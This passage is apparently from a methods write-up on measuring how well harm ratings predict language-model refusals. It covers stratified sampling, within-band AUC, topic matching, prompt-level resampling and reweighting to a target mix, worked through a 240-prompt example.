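Zuev (2013) shows that Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation only when the strata differ in spread, as they do here. Yu notes in *Sampling* that proportional allocation can also leave very few cases in the strata of most interest. In this example it leaves 19 borderline prompts, far too few to estimate an AUC within that band.

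Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, which researchers don't know before they start. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats this as a problem of learning the standard deviations and choosing the next cases at the same time. *Stratified Sampling* warns that Neyman allocation can do worse than a simple random sample if the guesses for the standard deviations are badly wrong.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated the spreads from a smaller model. They had it answer every question ten times, sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed in meaning, and sampled more questions from strata where the answers varied more. The estimate of the larger model's error rate stays unbiased even if the smaller model predicts the spreads poorly, because questions are drawn at random within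 each stratum. On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the method needed on average 22.9% fewer labelled answers than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

A smaller model could similarly help a refusal study decide how many prompts to take from each stratum. But the study shouldn't use that model to define the strata, because grouping prompts that a similar model refuses only some of the time partly selects on refusals.

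These allocations are all designed to estimate an overall average. If the main result is the within-band AUC, most of the prompts should be borderline, with just enough clear cases to estimate the other AUCs. A set of 240 might have 200 borderline prompts and 20 in each clear stratum. *PluriHarms* also favours the middle harm levels.

### Matching on topic and wording

Oversampling the borderline band doesn't remove every easy comparison. Suppose the band contains 50 prompts about chemistry, all rated 6, and 50 about copyright, all rated 4. The model refuses 80% of the chemistry prompts and 20% of the copyright ones. The AUC within the band is 0.80, but only because the ratings separate the two topics. Within each topic, every prompt has the same rating, so the AUC is 0.5.

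A within-topic AUC counts only pairs of prompts on the same topic, so it is informative only if each topic has prompts at several harm levels. For lock-picking, these could be about a padlock on one's own suitcase, the front door of a rented flat and a neighbour's shed.

Averaging the AUCs computed within each topic loses little precision if refusals are spread evenly over the topics. With a true AUC of 0.6 and ten topics, each with 20 refused and 20 answered prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.029, compared with 0.028 for a single AUC over all 400 prompts. Topics that the model always refuses or always answers contribute no pairs of refused and answered prompts, so a pilot should check for them too.

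Prompt length and vocabulary can also reveal the harm level. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference in prompt length between the tiers of their matched triples, and they checked that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier. The length test is fairly weak because, with 47 prompts per tier, the share of prompts below some length could differ between tiers by more than 25 percentage points without reaching significance. Comparing lengths within each triple would be more sensitive.

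The system prompt should be the same for every response. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 of their prompts with four alternative system prompts. Results varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

### More prompts or more responses

With a fixed budget, more responses to each prompt mean fewer prompts. Let B be the variance of the refusal probabilities between prompts and V the average of p(1 − p). With n prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the average refusal rate is

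(B + V/k) / n

If the probabilities are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, B is 0.03 and V is 0.22. The standard error from 1,000 responses is then 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 prompts answered once each, 1.9 with 200 answered five times each, and 2.9 with 50 answered twenty times each.

More prompts would therefore be better if they cost nothing, but someone has to write each one, match it to others and have people rate it. If a prompt costs c times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt is √(c × V/B). This is about 3 when the costs are equal and about 9 when a prompt costs ten times as much. Even when prompts are cheap, the researcher needs at least two responses to some of them to measure how random the refusals are.

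### How many refused and answered prompts

The precision of the within-band AUC depends on how many prompts in the band were refused and how many were answered. The table applies Hanley and McNeil's formula to a true AUC of 0.6, with one outcome per prompt. The last column gives the chance that a study would find a significant difference from 0.5 in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Refused and answered | Standard error | 95% interval around an estimate of 0.6 | Chance of detection |
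|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of each | 0.09 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 18% |
| 50 of each | 0.06 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 40% |
| 100 of each | 0.04 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 69% |
| 200 of each | 0.03 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 94% |

A study with 20 of each would miss the link more than four times in five, and a study needs about 130 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Hanley and McNeil warn that a small study can easily miss a real difference, and note that halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

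An uneven split between refused and answered prompts makes the estimate less precise. If the model refuses only 5% of 400 borderline prompts, the study has 20 refusals and 380 answers, and the standard error is 0.07, compared with 0.03 for an even split. Adding more answered prompts helps only a little, because the 20 refusals limit the precision.

Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, cautions that such projections are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance. Hanley and McNeil's approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ are assumptions of this kind. There is a safe upper limit, however. With n prompts of each kind and one outcome per prompt, the standard error can't exceed

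√(A(1 − A) / n)

If each refused prompt is matched at random with a different answered one, the share of correctly ordered matches has a variance of at most A(1 − A)/n. The AUC is the average of this share over all possible matchings. Averaging quantities with the same variance can't increase it, so the AUC's variance is also at most A(1 − A)/n. With A = 0.6 and 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error is at most 0.049, so a cautious researcher would plan for 0.05 instead of 0.04.

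### Intervals from resampling prompts

Repeated responses to one prompt aren't independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose a study has 20 refused and 20 answered prompts, with five responses per prompt, and all five always agree. Treating these as 100 independent refusals and 100 independent answers would give a standard error of 0.04, when the correct standard error is 0.09.

Resampling whole prompts avoids this error. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement from each stratum, keeping the original number per stratum and all of each prompt's ratings and responses. The researcher then calculates the within-band AUC and slope, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each statistic is its 95% interval. If the prompts come in matched families, such as triples or paraphrases, the researcher should draw whole families.

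*Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio, 2026) tested this approach on simulated health surveys, which often sample people in clusters such as neighbourhoods. Methods that resampled whole clusters within strata gave intervals that contained the true AUC about as often as they should. Resampling individuals tended to underestimate the variance, so the intervals were too narrow. The problem shrank as the number of clusters per stratum grew.

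The right clustering unit also depends on the claim. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere. The 95% interval was 15 to 30 with prompts as the clusters and 6 to 78 with models as the clusters. The wider interval is appropriate for a claim about models in general, while clustering by prompt is right for a claim about how one model would respond to new prompts.

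### Testing the ratings against a three-level label

To be useful, the ratings have to predict refusals better than a plain label of harmless, borderline or dangerous. A regression can test whether they do by giving each stratum its own constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_h + b × rating

where a_h is the constant for stratum h. If b is zero, the ratings add nothing to the label. A stratum that the model always refuses or always answers contributes nothing to b, so with perfectly clear cases the test reduces to the slope within the band. Giving each topic its own constant as well turns it into a within-topic test.

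The label should come from people or a fixed rule, because a label from the model under test could already contain much of the information in that model's ratings.

A researcher can also compare two pooled AUCs, one for the ratings and one for the label. The comparison has to allow for the fact that both use the same prompts. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains that two AUCs from the same cases are correlated, which reduces the uncertainty about their difference. If r is the correlation between them, then

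SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Iparragirre and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by calculating both AUCs in every resample and recording the difference.

The correlation between the two AUCs matters a lot when most prompts are clear cases. If the ratings ordered the borderline prompts in the 240-prompt example with an AUC of 0.7, their overall AUC would be only 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 higher than the label's. If the two AUCs were independent, the standard error of their difference would also be about 0.008, and the gain would look like noise. Because they share the same prompts, the standard error is about 0.003. The pooled comparison is then as sensitive as the within-band one, but a difference of 0.008 is much harder to interpret than an AUC of 0.7.

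### Crossing risk and benefit

If the question concerns benefit as well as risk, the band should contain every combination of low and high values of each. Crossing them removes the correlation that otherwise makes their regression weights imprecise. For lock-picking, the four combinations could look like this, with invented refusal rates:

| Request | Risk | Benefit | Refused | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
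| Open a suitcase padlock, out of curiosity | Low | Low | 50% | 0 |
| Open a suitcase padlock, with medicine inside | Low | High | 27% | −1 |
| Open a front-door lock, out of curiosity | High | Low | 73% | 1 |
| Open a front-door lock, with medicine inside | High | High | 50% | 0 |

Higher risk raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 at either level of benefit, and higher benefit lowers them by 1 at either level of risk. A study that included only the first and last rows would find a refusal rate of 50% in both and might conclude that risk has no effect.

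With 50 prompts in each cell and one response to each, the effects of risk and benefit each have a standard error of about 0.3, so the study would very probably detect effects of this size. It could also test whether benefit matters more when the risk is high, but that comparison has a standard error of about 0.6 and would need four times as many prompts for the same precision.

People should assign the prompts to the cells. The model's own risk and benefit ratings may still be correlated within the crossed set, so the researcher should check that the risk ratings change mainly with the intended risk and the benefit ratings mainly with the intended benefit.

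### Reweighting to a target mix

The table of AUCs for pairs of strata lets anyone calculate the pooled AUC for another mix of prompts. Let t_k be the share of stratum k in the target mix and r_k the model's refusal rate in that stratum. The shares of the refused and answered prompts that come from each stratum are then

p_j = t_j r_j / Σ_k t_k r_k

q_k = t_k (1 − r_k) / Σ_j t_j (1 − r_j)

These shares go into the same formula as before, Σ_j Σ_k p_j × q_k × AUC_jk.

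For the 240 prompts and a target mix of 90% harmless, 8% borderline and 2% dangerous, two thirds of the refused prompts and 4.3% of the answered ones are borderline. So when each refused prompt is paired with each answered one, both are borderline in only 2.8% of pairs, and the pooled AUC is 0.986.

Iparragirre and colleagues use an equivalent method that weights individual cases. Each prompt's weight is its stratum's target share divided by the number of prompts in the stratum, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two prompts' weights. In this example, one harmless prompt has the same weight as 45 dangerous ones.

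With weights this large, small errors in the estimates for harmless prompts can change the result. The model refused none of the 96 harmless prompts, but it would have about a 5% chance of doing so even if its true refusal rate were 3%. The next table assumes that the model's refusals of harmless prompts are unrelated to the prompts' harm ratings.

| True refusal rate for harmless prompts | Pooled AUC on the target mix |
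|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 3% | 0.83 |

A precise figure for this mix would take many more harmless prompts. Resampling doesn't reveal the imprecision, because every resample of the 96 answered prompts also contains no refusals.

Reweighting also can't correct for unrepresentative prompts within a stratum. If the researcher's borderline prompts are about locks and users' borderline prompts are about medicines, weighting the borderline stratum correctly doesn't fix the mismatch. The best source for a target mix is a random sample of the requests the claim is about, sorted by the same rule as the study's prompts. A researcher without such a sample can choose several mixes before seeing the AUCs and report results for each.

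### Reporting the 240-prompt example

Analysed this way, the 240 prompts give the following results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Refused and answered, harmless | 0 and 96 |
| Refused and answered, borderline | 24 and 24 |
| Refused and answered, dangerous | 96 and 0 |
| Within-band AUC (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) |
| Within-band slope (95% interval) | 0 (−0.7 to 0.7) |
| AUC for each other pair of strata | 1 |
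| Pooled AUC of the ratings | 0.98 |
| Pooled AUC of the three-level label | 0.98 |
| Pooled AUC on the target mix | 0.99 if the model never refuses harmless prompts |

The report would say that the ratings separate the three strata perfectly but don't improve on the three-level label. It would also say that the study found no link within the band but had too few borderline prompts to rule out a weak one, since the AUC's interval includes 0.6. The slope within the band is more conclusive because its interval excludes 1.45, the slope over all the prompts. The overall relation therefore doesn't continue through the band at the same strength.

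The same number of prompts could have given a more precise result if all of them had been borderline. With 200 borderline prompts, half of them refused, an AUC of 0.5 would have an interval of about 0.42 to 0.58, and the slope's standard error would fall from 0.35 to 0.17.

### Whether a borderline set is artificial too

No service receives only borderline requests, and the within-band AUC, like the pooled AUC of a set full of clear cases, depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model. It also changes with the width of the band. For Model A, whose slope is 1 across the whole scale, widening the band from ratings of 4–6 to ratings of 3–7 raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82. Studies should therefore report the band's limits and the slope alongside the AUC.

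The right figure depends on the claim. A company that wants to forecast which requests its model will refuse should use the pooled AUC on its own traffic. That calculation should include the easy requests because the company receives them too.

Even then, the pooled AUC doesn't give the share of forecasts that would be right. Hanley and McNeil note that it leaves out the real proportions of the two groups and how much each kind of error matters. If the model refused no harmless prompts, a rule that predicts refusal for ratings of 5 or more would flag about 7% of requests on the target mix. The model would answer more than a third of those, despite the AUC of 0.986.

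A claim that harm ratings guide the model's difficult decisions needs the within-band result, because clear cases provide no evidence about those decisions.
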